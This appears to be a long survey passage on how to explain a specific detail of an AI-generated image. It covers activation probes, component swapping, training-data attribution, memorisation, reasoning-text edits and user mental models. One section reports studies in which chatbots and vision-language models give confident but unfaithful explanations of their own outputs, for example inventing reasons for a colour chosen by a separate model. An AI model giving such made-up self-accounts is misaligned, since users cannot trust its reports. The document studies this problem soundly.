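The oracle could read some kinds of detail earlier than others. Its answers about layout, lighting and viewpoint improved relatively little after step 6. Its answers about texture, clothing, hair and colour improved much more, with most of the gain for colour coming between steps 6 and 13. This seems to conflict with the finding that colour becomes fixed early, but Görgün and colleagues tested whether a new prompt could still change a table's colour, while the oracle had to name the colours of many things, including small ones. Yamamoto and colleagues also point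 out that a wrong answer doesn't show that the information is missing, since the oracle may have failed to extract it.

A correct answer at step 6 would narrow the search for a cause. If the flowers' yellow color can already be read from the activations, the relevant events probably happened in the first few steps. But that doesn't explain why they happened. If a user asked the oracle "why will the flowers be yellow?", it would probably produce an answer. But it was trained on questions about what was in the prompts and pictures, and nothing in the training rewarded correct answers about causes.

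### From answers to components

The oracle can also help change pictures. Yamamoto and colleagues chose an answer, such as "A pencil sketch", and trained a small set of adjustments to the image model that made the oracle more likely to give that answer at step 6. If the oracle had been relying on accidental patterns, the adjustments might have changed its answers without changing the pictures as intended.

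When the researchers allowed only small changes to the rest of the image, the adjustments worked in 40.6% of pictures, averaged over eight attributes. Concept Sliders, an established method, worked in 16.8%, and the same training with a vision-language model in place of the oracle worked in 16.4%. With larger changes allowed, the oracle's lead over Concept Sliders was smaller, at 81.2% to 75.8%. The researchers chose the strength of each adjustment on the same 32 prompts they used to report the results, so all the figures are somewhat inflated.

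They then used the oracle to look for the parts of the image model responsible for an attribute. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a red door and a blue door, and ran both from the same noise. For each of 1,375 components they calculated:

score = (output in run A − output in run B) · g

Here g measures how much a small change in the component's output would shift the oracle from one answer towards the other, averaged over a series of points between the two runs. A component gets a high score if its output differed between the runs and the difference mattered to the oracle's answer.

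The scores are estimates, so the researchers checked them by repeating one run with the outputs of the highest-scoring components replaced by their outputs from the other run. On average across five attributes, swapping four components changed the attribute in 56.2% of cases, and swapping 32 changed it in 86.3%. Swapping 32 random components changed it in 12.5%. For the colour of a door, swapping four components worked half the time and swapping 16 worked in 15 of 16 pairs, while random swaps never worked.

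This is stronger evidence about causes than ordinary steering provides, because the replacement outputs come from a real run of the same model rather than from pushing the activations by an arbitrary amount. Some components were important for everything, especially one in the first block, but others mattered mainly for one attribute. In a separate test, the researchers adjusted only eight components to make doors blue. This worked in 33.0% of pictures with the components chosen for door colour, in 24.5% with components chosen for a different attribute, and in 9.5% with random ones. So door colour depends more on the components chosen for it than on the others tested, but not only on them.

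The door experiment still isn't quite what the user needs, because its prompts named the colours. The components may be the ones that carry a colour from the prompt into the picture. Different components might matter when the prompt doesn't mention a colour, especially if Zaleska and colleagues are right that the model handles requested and unrequested details differently.

### Back to the yellow flowers

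A researcher with an open model could adapt these methods to one picture of a doctor with yellow flowers. The most direct test would be to repeat the run with the same seed and switch off a suspected "yellow" feature only in the region of the bouquet. As a control, the researcher would also switch off several other features of similar strength. If the flowers lose their yellow only when the suspected feature is off, and the doctor and the background stay the same, that would be good evidence that the feature helped make these flowers yellow.

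A researcher could also swap components between a run with yellow flowers and a run with red ones, but a suitable second run is hard to find. Two seeds give different bouquets in different places, so a swap might replace the whole bouquet along with its colour. Yamamoto and colleagues avoided this by keeping the noise the same and changing the prompt, but if the user didn't request the colour, the prompt has no colour word to change. The researcher might have to alter the noise slightly until the flowers turn red and the rest of the picture stays much the same, and such a small change may not exist.

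Suppose the experiment shows that a feature in a late block made the flowers yellow from step 8 onwards. That would be a faithful but partial explanation, and it could help an engineer correct the model's tendencies. The user would probably still ask why that feature was active. The answer would depend on the noise and the training pictures, and the activations alone don't show which pictures mattered.

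As with heat maps, users can't do any of this with a picture from ChatGPT or Midjourney. They could study an open model instead to learn how it makes flowers yellow, but models differed in the timing experiments, so another model may do it differently.

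## Tracing an image to the training pictures behind it

A generator learns what flowers look like from its training pictures, so an obvious way to explain why it made them yellow is to point to the pictures it learned from. Data attribution estimates which training images most influenced a given output. Much of the research comes from Adobe and Sony, and one motive is to work out how to pay the people whose pictures a generator used.

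### What counts as influence

*Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models by Unlearning Synthesized Images* (Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues, 2024) defines a set of training images as influential for an output if a model trained from scratch without those images could no longer produce it.

To apply this definition, researchers must be able to tell whether the retrained model still produces the same picture. They can compare pictures made from the same seed, because two diffusion models trained separately on the same data produce very similar pictures from the same noise. In *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew* (2026), Serrà, Goswami and colleagues retrained small models without a random 40% of their training images and still got very similar pictures. So if removing a much smaller set turns the yellow flowers red, that set probably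 mattered.

Retraining the model to find the set of training images behind a picture is impractical. Wang and colleagues worked with a model trained on MSCOCO, a collection of 118,287 captioned photographs. Testing the photographs one at a time would mean training 118,287 models, and the number of possible sets of 500 photographs has about 1,400 digits. Commercial generators are trained on far more pictures. Researchers therefore estimate a score for each training image and retrain, if at all, only to check the images with the highest scores.

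### Searching for similar pictures

The way to estimate which training images influenced a picture with the least computation is to find the ones that most resemble it. Programs such as CLIP and DINO turn each image into a list of numbers, and a search finds the training images whose lists are closest to the picture's. *Nonparametric Data Attribution for Diffusion Models* (2025) instead compares small patches of the images, and needs the training images but not the model.

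Wang, Efros and colleagues (2023) tested such searches in *Evaluating Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models* by making pictures with a known source. They customised Stable Diffusion by training it a little further, either on one photograph of an object or on an average of about seven pictures in one style. They made more than 18,000 customised models and over 4 million images. They then mixed these training examples with a million other pictures and checked how many of the examples a search put in its top ten.

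Searches found 19% to 55% of the examples for objects and 17% to 23% for styles, depending on the program. Guessing would find about one in 100,000. A program designed to recognise artistic style did worse than general-purpose ones, even on styles. Training the programs further on the customised pictures improved their results.

A search can have more than one right answer. For "a charcoal painting of a bird", it could reasonably return charcoal drawings or photographs of birds. Customising a model also gives the examples used unusually strong influence. When the team customised models on 1,000 unrelated photographs, a program's score on the original test was a weaker guide to how well it would find those photographs. An ordinary picture of a doctor with flowers differs even more from the test, because the model was not customised on a special example to produce it.

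### Unlearning the picture

A more direct test would make the model forget one training image and check whether it could still draw the yellow flowers. But this would take a separate procedure for every training image. In 2024, Wang and colleagues turned the test around, so that one procedure covers them all:

1. Adjust the model so that it gets worse at guessing the noise added to the generated picture.
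2. Hold back changes to the parts of the model that matter for other pictures, so that it doesn't forget those too.
3. For every training image, compare the model's error (its loss) before and after.
4. Rank the training images by the difference.

score = loss after unlearning − loss before unlearning

If forgetting the yellow flowers makes the model much worse at one photograph of tulips, that photograph gets a high score. The method assumes that if forgetting the generated picture affects a training photograph, the photograph also influenced the picture. Serrà and colleagues point out that this doesn't establish a causal link, although experiments have found a correlation.

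Wang and colleagues therefore checked their results by retraining. For each of 110 generated pictures, they removed the 500, 1,000 or 4,000 top-ranked photographs, trained a new model from scratch and used the same prompt and noise again. They did the same for rival methods, including D-TRAK, which builds on influence functions. An influence function estimates the effect of removing training image i with a formula:

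influence of image i ≈ gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the direction in which training on image i moves the model's parameters, H describes how strongly the rest of the training set resists that movement, and g describes how the movement affects the output. D-TRAK changes the error measure used in this calculation, and its developers don't fully understand why that helps.

Unlearning took 2.28 hours per query, because the program had to run the model on every training image. Wang, Hertzmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Data Attribution for Text-to-Image Models*, reduced this to 18.7 milliseconds, compared with 21.5 seconds to generate the picture. They used an improved version of unlearning to rank 10,000 candidate training images for each of 5,000 generated pictures. They then trained a small network on these rankings to convert images and their captions into lists of numbers, so that a generated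 picture's list is close to those of the training images that influenced it most. A new query then needs only a quick search of these lists.

The table shows the results of retraining without the images each method had chosen. Higher numbers are better because they mean the new model did worse on the original picture.

| How the images were chosen | Time per query | Rise in loss, 500 removed (thousandths) | Rise in loss, 4,000 removed (thousandths) | Change in picture, 4,000 removed (hundredths) |
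|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | – | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Similarity search with DINO | 11.6 ms | 4.8 | 8.1 | 5.9 |
| D-TRAK | 46.7 s | 5.4 | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| Unlearning (2024) | 2.28 h | 5.6 | 9.8 | 6.1 |
| Improved unlearning (2025) | 2.28 h | 5.8 | 10.7 | 7.5 |
| Fast version (2025) | 18.7 ms | 5.3 | 9.4 | 6.3 |

The 2024 method narrowly beat D-TRAK on loss, but removing the training images D-TRAK identified changed the generated pictures more. The change in the picture matters more to someone asking about yellow flowers, and by that measure the fast version was only slightly better than an ordinary search with DINO.

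Wang and colleagues also applied the fast version to Stable Diffusion and a collection of 400 million images, where a query takes a few seconds. Retraining Stable Diffusion would have cost too much, so they checked only whether the fast rankings agreed with the slow ones, using 100,000 preselected candidates per picture. Nobody has shown that Stable Diffusion would produce a different picture if it were trained without the top-ranked images. The fast version also learns only the order of the images, so a user can't tell whether the first one mattered a great deal or hardly more than the thousandth.

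### Different methods, different lists

Serrà and colleagues repeated the comparison on three small datasets. They scored each method by how often retraining without the images it selected changed a picture more than retraining without random images. Selecting images at random would score 50%. The 2024 unlearning method scored 51% to 55%, and their own version of unlearning scored 76% to 90%. Their version keeps training on the original data while it unlearns the picture, and it measures each image's loss with the same noise before and after unlearning. Using different noise cut its scores by about 19%.

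These results are hard to reconcile with the table. Serrà and colleagues used different models and pictures no more than 64 pixels wide, and they tuned the older method's settings on only one of the three datasets. The results may differ because the older method is sensitive to such choices, which would itself be a problem for someone who wants to use it on a new model and can't afford to retrain. Hardly any two methods shared more than 35% of their top images, so two investigators using different methods could give a user mostly different lists for the same picture of yellow flowers.

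Speed is no longer the main obstacle on small datasets. The method in *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) uses the generator's own activations to answer queries in milliseconds, and keeps most of the accuracy of a much slower method.

Most methods trace the whole picture, while the user wants to know about one colour. In a 2024 paper, Wang and colleagues narrowed the question by making the model unlearn only part of a picture. Unlearning a stop sign led to different training images than unlearning a motorcycle. An investigator could do the same with the bouquet, but the results still wouldn't separate the influence of colour from that of shape.

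Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Attributing HOW, Not Just WHICH*, try to find the training images behind a single feature of a picture, such as its colour. They run the model on the same noisy picture under two conditions that differ only in that feature, such as red and blue, and record how its activations differ over the denoising steps. They then look for training images that produce a similar pattern. In one test, they trained a model on blue triangles, blue circles and red circles, then had it draw red triangles. The top-ranked training image had the right colour 90.8% of the time when they searched by colour, and the right shape 91.2% of the time when they searched by shape. These scores show that the method can find training images that share the chosen feature, but not that the model needed those particular images.

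### A thousand yellow flowers

Suppose the training set contains a thousand pictures of yellow flowers, and any one of them would be enough to make the doctor's flowers yellow. If an investigator removes one and retrains the model, the flowers stay yellow because of the other 999. Someone who tests the pictures one at a time would therefore conclude that none of them had any influence, even though removing all thousand would change the flowers' colour.

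Philosophers call this overdetermination. The bearded doctor was a simple example, since either of two words was enough to produce a man. Real training pictures have less influence than the ones in this example, and each makes yellow only slightly more likely, but removing one would still rarely change the colour.

The Shapley value, an idea from game theory, is one way to divide the credit. If the thousand pictures were added to the training set in random order, only the first would change the colour of the flowers. Each picture is equally likely to be first, so each gets a thousandth of the credit. That might be a fair way to split a payment, but it is a much less useful explanation than saying that the training set contained a lot of yellow flowers.

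Adding up separate scores doesn't solve the problem either, because the sum can exaggerate what near-duplicates contributed together. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) explains that two near-duplicates can each look highly influential even though having both has about the same effect as having one.

Dai and Gifford (2024), in *Ablation Based Counterfactuals*, found signs of overdetermination in image generators. They combined about 22 small diffusion models, each trained on a different half of the data, and averaged their predictions. To remove a source, such as one picture or one artist, they dropped every model trained on it. Across 23 of these combinations, any single source mattered less as the training set grew. In another experiment, on pure black-and-white handwritten digits, 14 of 3,731 outputs stayed exactly the same whichever source they removed.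 They call such pictures unattributable. But they removed only one source at a time, so a group of sources could still explain the pictures.

In *What If This Source Had Never Been Used?*, Murata, Takida and colleagues (2026) gave a generator a separate add-on for each source, so that they could remove any combination of sources without retraining. Two of the add-ons had learned nearly the same invented character, which disappeared from the picture only when both were removed. This design gives exact answers, but only for models built that way from the start, and it doesn't cover the pictures that trained the underlying model. If the yellow flowers came from those pictures, this method can't trace them.

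Even knowing everything about the thousand pictures would explain only why the model often produces yellow flowers. If another seed produces red ones, the difference comes from the starting noise.

### Near-copies

Sometimes a single training picture explains the result, because generators can memorise a training image and reproduce it almost exactly. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the best-known demonstration, in which Carlini and colleagues recovered training images from Stable Diffusion in 2023. They confirmed 94 by a strict measure of similarity and counted 109 near-copies by eye. If the doctor, the flowers and the folds of the coat all match one training photograph, that photograph explains the yellow and nearly everything else in the picture.

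Carlini and colleagues looked for images that appeared many times in the training data. Removing one copy of such an image might change nothing, so the retraining test has to remove every copy. This is another case of overdetermination, but here the thousand files all contain the same photograph, so it makes sense to call that photograph the source.

Signs of near-copying can also appear in the model's calculations. *Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes earlier research that linked memorisation to prompts that affect the network's guesses unusually strongly, and used this link to find the words that trigger a copy. Memorisation is harder to detect when the generator has memorised only part of an image.

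Unless an output nearly copies a training image, resemblance is weak evidence that the training image influenced it. Dai and Gifford used a training set of 8,192 handwritten digits and found training images very close to some outputs, but removing those images made no visible difference to the outputs. Pictures of simple things, such as a bunch of tulips, often look alike anyway.

Whether an output copies a training picture in the legal sense is a separate question. A photograph can make yellow tulips more likely without any recognisable part of it appearing in the output, and copyright generally protects a photographer's particular image, not the colour of the flowers. Dai and Gifford suggest that unattributable pictures might escape existing copyright standards, because the model could have made them without access to any particular work. That is doubtful, because the model did have access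 to the works it was trained on, and showing that it could have made a picture without one of them doesn't show that the work contributed nothing. Companies may also be liable for copying pictures into a training set, whatever the outputs look like.

### What users of commercial products can find out

Someone who made a picture with ChatGPT or Midjourney can't use any of these methods. Most need both the model and its training images, and a similarity search still needs the images. A reverse image search on the web may turn up a near-copy, which would be a strong lead. If it finds only similar pictures, the user can't tell whether the company trained on them, let alone whether they influenced the result.

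The EU's AI Act requires companies that offer general-purpose AI models, including large image generators, to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, released in July 2025, they must name the large public datasets they used. For material collected from the web, they must list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken, though smaller companies can list fewer. For commercially licensed collections, they need only state the type of content, such as images. They don't have to list individual works. Companies have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

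A user might therefore learn that a generator's training data included pictures from a particular photo-sharing site. A photographer who posts there would have reason to ask the company more. But the summary wouldn't show how many of the site's pictures had yellow flowers, or whether any of those pictures affected the one the user got.

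## Asking the system to explain itself

For most users, the obvious way to find out why the flowers are yellow is to ask the chatbot, which doesn't require open weights or training images. The chatbot will usually reply fluently. Some systems also write about a picture before drawing it. This reasoning text might have helped make the flowers yellow, and researchers can test whether it did. An answer given afterwards can't have affected the picture, so it is useful only if the chatbot can find out what made the flowers yellow.

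### What the chat model has to go on

In many products, the model that answers the question didn't draw the picture. OpenAI's developer guide shows a chat model, GPT-6 Astra, calling a separate image model as a tool. xAI's developer guide describes a similar arrangement for its Imagine models.

In OpenAI's example, the tool returns an identifier, a type, a status, the revised prompt and the picture, but no seed or activations. When the user later asks about the flowers, the chat model can use the conversation, the revised prompt and the picture, if the product has kept all three in its context.

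The chat model can answer some questions about a picture from the revised prompt. If that prompt contains "yellow tulips", the model can point to the phrase. Explaining why it wrote "yellow" is harder. A language model processes its earlier words again when it continues a conversation, so it may have access to some trace of what led to the phrase, but its answer won't necessarily reflect that trace.

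If the revised prompt doesn't mention a colour, the chat model has little more information than the user about why the image generator used it. If the chat model replies, "I chose yellow to suggest hope," the answer may be only a plausible guess, and "I" makes two separate models sound like one.

A user can check how easily a chatbot produces such answers. In a new chat, they could upload a photograph of a doctor with red flowers, tell the chatbot that it made the picture, and ask why it chose red. If it explains the red just as confidently, its confidence about the yellow flowers is no evidence that it explained them correctly.

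Explanations of blocked pictures have similar limits. When OpenAI's safety checks block a picture, the developer may receive an error message that gives the stage of the check and a broad category, such as harassment or violence. The message leaves out the internal labels and scores, and OpenAI advises most developers to show users only a generic notice. Any more detailed reason from a chatbot that relies on this message is probably a guess.

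### When models explain their own answers

Models can also be wrong about what their own answers depend on. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how ten vision-language models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, understand images, not how they make them. In one task, a model named a film's genres from either the plot summary or the poster, then predicted what it would answer if it had both. The researchers then supplied the missing item and compared the new answer with the prediction.

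The models predicted a change in a median of 9.6% of cases, but their answers changed in 70.1%. Across four tasks, answers changed more often than predicted in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and never changed in the other two.

The models predicted too few changes partly because of how the question was worded. The prompt told them that repeating their answer was expected if the missing item would add nothing. When the researchers removed this hint for two of the models, the predicted rate on the film task rose from 10.3% to 32.0%. But in most retests with different wordings, the models still predicted too few changes.

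The models' explanations of answers they had already given were also unreliable. When the models had both the summary and the poster, their reports implied in 48.8% of cases that the summary alone would have led to the same answer but the poster alone would not. Tests with one item at a time showed that this was true in 25.5% of cases. The models were better at identifying relevant evidence in questions about driving scenes. When their explanations singled out one of two sets of cameras, that set contained the evidence 97.3% of the time.

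A chat model has a harder task when it explains a picture from a separate image generator, because it didn't generate the picture itself. Javadov and colleagues didn't measure how often such explanations are wrong, but their findings give no reason to expect these explanations to be more accurate.

### One model for text and pictures

Unified multimodal models, such as the open model BAGEL, use one system to write text and make pictures. When such a model explains a picture it made, its answer could in principle draw on the activations that shaped the picture.

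*The Elephant in the Question* (2026) shows that information can pass from the text side to the image side. The researchers took a model's activations for one piece of text, inserted them into a minimal drawing prompt, and had the model's own image generator draw the result. The same word could produce different pictures in different contexts, especially if it had two meanings. In five of the six models they tested, the pictures also revealed concepts that the text hadn't named. A complete transcript of a unified model's reasoning might therefore omit an idea that influenced the picture.

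To explain the yellow flowers, the model would need information to pass the other way, from the drawing process to the text. Using one system for both doesn't guarantee that. *UniCorn* (2026) reports that unified models can be good at judging whether a picture matches a description but fail to use this ability when they draw. *Reversing the Flow* (2026) tested whether a unified model could write editing instructions that would help it understand a picture. The instructions were workable, but the model was poor at choosing helpful ones. Yamamoto and colleagues got useful answers from an image generator's activations, but they had to train a separate language model to read the activations.

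Users often can't tell which kind of system they have. *UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), a test of how well pictures follow reasoning text, left out Google's Nano Banana Pro because Google doesn't disclose whether the system is one model or several. Developers also can't get its full reasoning.

### Editing the reasoning text

Reasoning text is easier to test than an answer given afterwards, because researchers can change it and see whether the picture changes. Xu, Zeng and Zhao (2026), in *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan*, did this with three open systems: BAGEL; T2I-R1, whose developers used rewards to train it to reason before drawing; and a combination of the language model Qwen3-8B and the older image model SDXL. They changed only the reasoning text and kept the prompt, settings and seeds the same.

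One of their experiments resembles the case of the yellow flowers because it used 20 prompts that left details open. For "A photo of a kitchen windowsill", the researchers wrote a plan with a green watering can, exactly two potted plants, a glass jar to the left of the can and no cat. They then changed one detail at a time, such as making the can pink or asking for five plants. They used three seeds for each scene, and a vision-language model checked the pictures without seeing the plans.

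The table gives two results for each system, in percentage points. The first is how much more often a detail appeared in the picture when the plan stated it than when the plan left it out. The second is how much more often the new detail appeared after an edit.

| Detail | BAGEL | T2I-R1 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of an object | 58 / 67 | 53 / 75 | 45 / 53 |
| Number of objects | 17 / 10 | 15 / 12 | 10 / −2 |
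| Left or right | 2 / 20 | 7 / 43 | −7 / −2 |
| Absence of an object | −13 / 37 | 0 / 57 | −12 / 27 |

Colour words in BAGEL's plan clearly affected its pictures, which had the planned colour 80% of the time when the plan stated it and 22% of the time when it didn't. If those rates are exact, at least 72.5% of the pictures that matched a stated colour would have had a different colour if the plan hadn't stated it. So if BAGEL's reasoning text mentions yellow flowers and the picture contains them, the text is probably part of the cause.

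That estimate comes from plans written by researchers. BAGEL's own plans for the same 20 scenes were vaguer and mostly about style. Only two contained a number, and none placed one object to the left or right of another.

The text is less reliable for other details. It might say there are exactly two plants when the picture shows four. Stating that an object was absent didn't help to keep it out, and may have made it more likely to appear. Moving the same sentences into the user's prompt helped only a little. BAGEL then drew the right number of objects in 43% of pictures, compared with 35% when the number was in the plan and 18% when it was in neither. The main problem was therefore the image generator's difficulty with counting, not the use of a plan.

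The exact wording also mattered. Paraphrasing a plan without changing its meaning reduced T2I-R1's success with colour by 37 points and BAGEL's by 10. This sensitivity may explain T2I-R1's odd result in the table, where changing "left" to "right" often moved the objects although stating the original arrangement had hardly helped.

Some text never reaches the image generator. SDXL's text encoder reads only 77 tokens, and 93% of Qwen3-8B's plans were longer. When the researchers cut the plans to fit, 272 of 286 pictures stayed identical, byte for byte. In the experiment with the 20 scenes, moving the details to the end of the plan reduced SDXL's success with colour from 67% to 20%, about the same as when the plan didn't mention a colour. A user who read the whole plan would have seen the colour without knowing that SDXL never received it.

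### What longer reasoning adds

Xu and colleagues also tested how much of a longer text is useful. They used 215 prompts that describe something without naming it, and an AI judge scored each picture from 0 to 2. BAGEL averaged 0.87 without reasoning text. Adding its own reasoning text, which averaged 131 words, raised the score by 0.40. General photography advice of the same length lowered it by 0.05, so extra words alone didn't help. One sentence from Qwen3-8B, which named the subject and briefly described it, raised the score by 0.34. On the prompts where both could be compared, the sentence and BAGEL's own text did about equally well.

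The other two systems showed the same pattern. Reasoning helped BAGEL most when BAGEL would otherwise have drawn the wrong thing, and did not help when BAGEL already drew the right thing. Xu and colleagues conclude that the image generator uses the text as a specification of what to draw, not as a plan to carry out step by step.

If so, "yellow tulips" may explain a good deal about the picture, while a sentence about hope and recovery may explain very little. Changing "yellow" to "red" would test whether the word affected the flowers, but not whether the model wrote "yellow" because of the hopeful mood. To test that, a researcher would have to change the mood, have the model write the rest of its text again, and see whether it chose another colour. Xu and colleagues measured only the effects of text the model had already written.

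### The sour cream problem

Reasoning text can affect a picture in a way that contradicts what the text means. One prompt in *UReason* describes a vendor who is about to put sour cream on a taco when the customer shouts "No dairy!" BAGEL's reasoning text contained the correct conclusion that the taco should have no sour cream, but the picture showed sour cream.

Yang and colleagues used prompts like this one, in which the system has to work out what the finished picture should contain. The reasoning text ended with a refined prompt that described only the final picture. They compared pictures made from the original prompt alone, the original prompt with the full reasoning, and the refined prompt alone. Their main results cover eight open models and 500 prompts. An AI judge checked each picture against a fixed requirement and agreed with human raters more than 92% of the time. The table shows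 the share of correct pictures for five of the models.

| Model | Original prompt | With full reasoning | Refined prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAGEL | 6.6% | 17.8% | 62.6% |
| UniCoT-v2 | 4.2% | 23.4% | 62.0% |
| ThinkMorph | 5.4% | 15.4% | 51.4% |
| T2I-R1 | 4.8% | 5.2% | 24.2% |
| UniMoE2 | 5.0% | 6.8% | 14.4% |

All eight models did best with the refined prompt alone. Faulty reasoning explains few of BAGEL's failures, because its reasoning was correct 93.4% of the time. Length explains little either, since repeating the refined prompt eight times lowered BAGEL's accuracy by only six points. The researchers then kept the refined prompt the same and put different text before it. Accuracy fell from 62.6% to 21.0% when that text was BAGEL's original thoughts, and to 16.4% when it was thoughts from an unrelated task.

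Yang and colleagues suspect that a word such as "cream" can make cream appear in the picture even when the sentence rules it out. Their attention maps connect the word with that part of the picture, though such maps are weak evidence of a cause. Naming the unwanted object can't be the whole explanation, because unrelated thoughts, which would rarely have named it, did even more damage. BAGEL's image generator seems to have trouble picking out the relevant description from any surrounding text.

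If the suspicion about "cream" is right, the reasoning text helped put cream in the picture, but anyone who read the text as an explanation would have expected a taco without cream. A text can therefore influence a picture and still be a misleading explanation of it.

### Plans with coordinates

In *The Plan, Not the Decoder*, Gonuguntla (2026) found a much closer match between text and picture in another open model, GoT-R1. Before generating a picture, GoT-R1 writes a plan that describes each object and gives the coordinates of a box for it. On 300 prompts about position, 94% of the pictures matched the arrangement in the plan.

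Gonuguntla then changed the plans. Swapping the boxes of two objects reduced the share of pictures that matched the prompt from 75.0% to 47.7%. On a separate set of prompts, swapping two colours in the plan lowered the score for correct colours from 78.8% to 56.1%. Both tests left the prompts unchanged, so the plan clearly influenced the pictures.

When GoT-R1 put objects in the wrong place, the mistake was usually already in the plan. About one plan in five contradicted the prompt. The plans were correct about 98% of the time when the prompt said "on the left of" but only about 55% of the time when it said "on the right of", even when both prompts described the same layout. Correcting the boxes in the plans and moving them further apart raised the share of correct pictures from 75.0% to 85.7%. A larger version of GoT-R1 produced better plans and followed them about as closely as the smaller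 one did.

These results depended heavily on the measure used. An AI model that answered questions about the pictures gave a higher score after the boxes were swapped, while an object detector recorded the fall in accuracy. Five human raters agreed with the detector much more often. An earlier version of the project had found that replacing GoT-R1's plans made its pictures worse, but some of the replacement plans were self-contradictory, which could produce duplicate objects or a cross between a man and a giraffe.

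### Why the results differ

*UReason* found that pictures could be wrong even when the reasoning was correct, while Gonuguntla found that the image generator followed plans that were themselves wrong. Gonuguntla attributes most of the apparent mismatch between reasoning and pictures in GoT-R1 to planning errors and poor measures. That explanation doesn't apply to BAGEL, because Yang and colleagues checked its reasoning directly and compared their judge with human raters.

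Much of the difference probably comes from the models themselves. GoT-R1's training rewarded pictures that matched the plan, and its plans contain coordinates. Xu and colleagues expected their conclusions not to apply to systems that use coordinates. These features would also explain why GoT-R1 followed instructions about position so much better than BAGEL did.

The studies by Xu and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues (*UReason*) are easier to compare, because both include BAGEL and T2I-R1. In both, a short description did at least as well as a long text, but the results differ on how much harm the extra text does. When Xu and colleagues added BAGEL's prose to a correct description, the score fell by only 0.13 on the scale from 0 to 2. In *UReason*, using the full reasoning instead of the refined prompt lowered BAGEL's score by 45 percentage points. The reasoning in *UReason* often mentions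 things that shouldn't appear in the picture, such as coffee that someone has already drunk. A picture in *UReason* also fails if one required detail is wrong, whereas Xu and colleagues' scale allows partial credit.

Xu and colleagues agree with Gonuguntla that colour words in the reasoning text affect the picture, which is encouraging for a user asking about yellow flowers. But the evidence covers only a few designs, since several models in *UReason*, such as Bagel-Zebra-CoT, are versions of BAGEL. None of the three studies tested the reasoning text in ChatGPT or Gemini.

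### Using the text as an explanation

The best argument for reasoning text is that it can be a real cause of the picture that the user can read and edit. Few people could interpret the noise or the activations, but anyone can understand "a bunch of yellow tulips" and change it to "a bunch of red tulips". The text is useful if it explains the detail the user asked about, even if it doesn't explain every other detail.

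A model's written reasoning can also reveal where a picture went wrong. One of Xu and colleagues' prompts asked for a bird that embodies French heritage, and BAGEL's reasoning ended up describing a spaniel in a palace. A user who saw only the picture might have blamed the image generator, but the mistake was already in the reasoning.

People who run an open model can edit the text and keep the seed the same. Users of commercial products can try a rougher version of this test if the product shows them the text. They can copy the final description into a new chat, change the colour and ask the system to use the edited wording exactly. *UReason*'s results suggest leaving out the thoughts that came before the description. Describing what should be in the picture is also safer than listing what shouldn't, so "a taco with beef and lettuce" is a better prompt than "a taco without sour cream".

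A user who has only the chatbot's answer can learn more by asking it for something they can check, such as a change to the prompt that should make the flowers red. Some chat models could run such tests themselves. xAI's can use the image tool more than once in a single request, so a user might ask it for five pictures from exactly the same prompt and a count of the flower colours. The user should still check the pictures and, if possible, the prompts, because the chat model may have changed the wording between runs.

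## Testing whether an explanation helps the user

A faithful explanation, such as the seed number, may still not help the user. *Right, No Matter Why* (2023), a study of AI fact-checking for health questions, makes a similar point and cites earlier research in which no kind of explanation helped people much if they knew little about the subject. Researchers therefore have to test explanations on people as well as on models.

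### Mental models and gulfs

A mental model is a user's working idea of how the system turns prompts into pictures. Donald Norman, who studies how people use technology, argued that people form these models by using a system, then rely on them to decide what to do and to interpret what happens. A mental model can be useful without being correct. A user who imagines the system as a painter following instructions may write good prompts, but will be confused when a prompt that says "no sour cream" produces a picture with sour cream in it.

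Norman described two gaps that a poor mental model makes harder to cross. The gulf of execution lies between what users intend and what the system lets them do. The gulf of evaluation lies between what the system does and what users can understand of it. Research on language models has added a gulf of envisioning, the difficulty of knowing what a system can do, putting an intention into words and anticipating the result.

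Users may have trouble expressing an intention, for example when they can picture the right bouquet but don't know what the flowers are called. They may also have trouble interpreting a result because they can't tell whether the prompt, the rewriter or the seed made the flowers yellow. An explanation might solve only one of these problems.

### What people believe about image generators

*How Creatives Approach GenAI Image Generation* (Liu, Kwan and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-stage study of artists and hobbyists. In the first stage, the researchers watched eight people try an unfamiliar image tool and interviewed them. Most wanted to know more about how such tools interpret prompts, but terms such as "training dataset" confused them. One participant said, "I don't know what half of these things mean", and typed in the box that looked right for typing.

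A survey then asked 159 people how they preferred to learn. Third-party tutorials, such as YouTube videos, were the favourite of 52.8%, while 29.6% preferred to experiment and 13.2% preferred the companies' own tutorials. Of the 105 who preferred some kind of tutorial, nearly all had tried technical ones on subjects such as diffusion models, but roughly half found them unhelpful.

Difficult terminology was the most common reason for not preferring tutorials, given by 37.0% of the 54 people who didn't prefer them. Among the 31 of those people who seldom used digital tools in their art, the figure was 64.5%. Both percentages match a count of 20, which suggests that everyone who gave this reason seldom used digital tools.

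For the third stage, Liu and colleagues built Peek-Box, a comic-style guide that explains image generation without jargon and shows how changes to a prompt affect the picture. Seventeen people each did four short tasks, two with the guide and two by experimenting on their own. Beforehand, ten of the 17 said they understood how image generators work, but their explanations suggested they didn't. Five thought the system searched for online images and combined them, and another five thought it retrieved pictures from an existing collection.

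These beliefs affect what people do next. Someone who thinks the generator found a photograph with yellow flowers may look for a better search term. Several participants blamed their own prompts for disappointing pictures, and one said it was "all about the prompt". Someone who believes this could spend an hour rewording a prompt when another seed would have produced red flowers.

Sixteen of 17 participants said the guide helped them understand the system for making pictures from text, and 15 of 17 said the same for making them from other images. On a five-point scale, average confusion was 2.33 with the guide and 2.68 without it, and average satisfaction was 3.91 with it and 3.36 without. Confidence was about the same. Liu and colleagues treat these ratings as context for the interviews, not as proof that the guide works.

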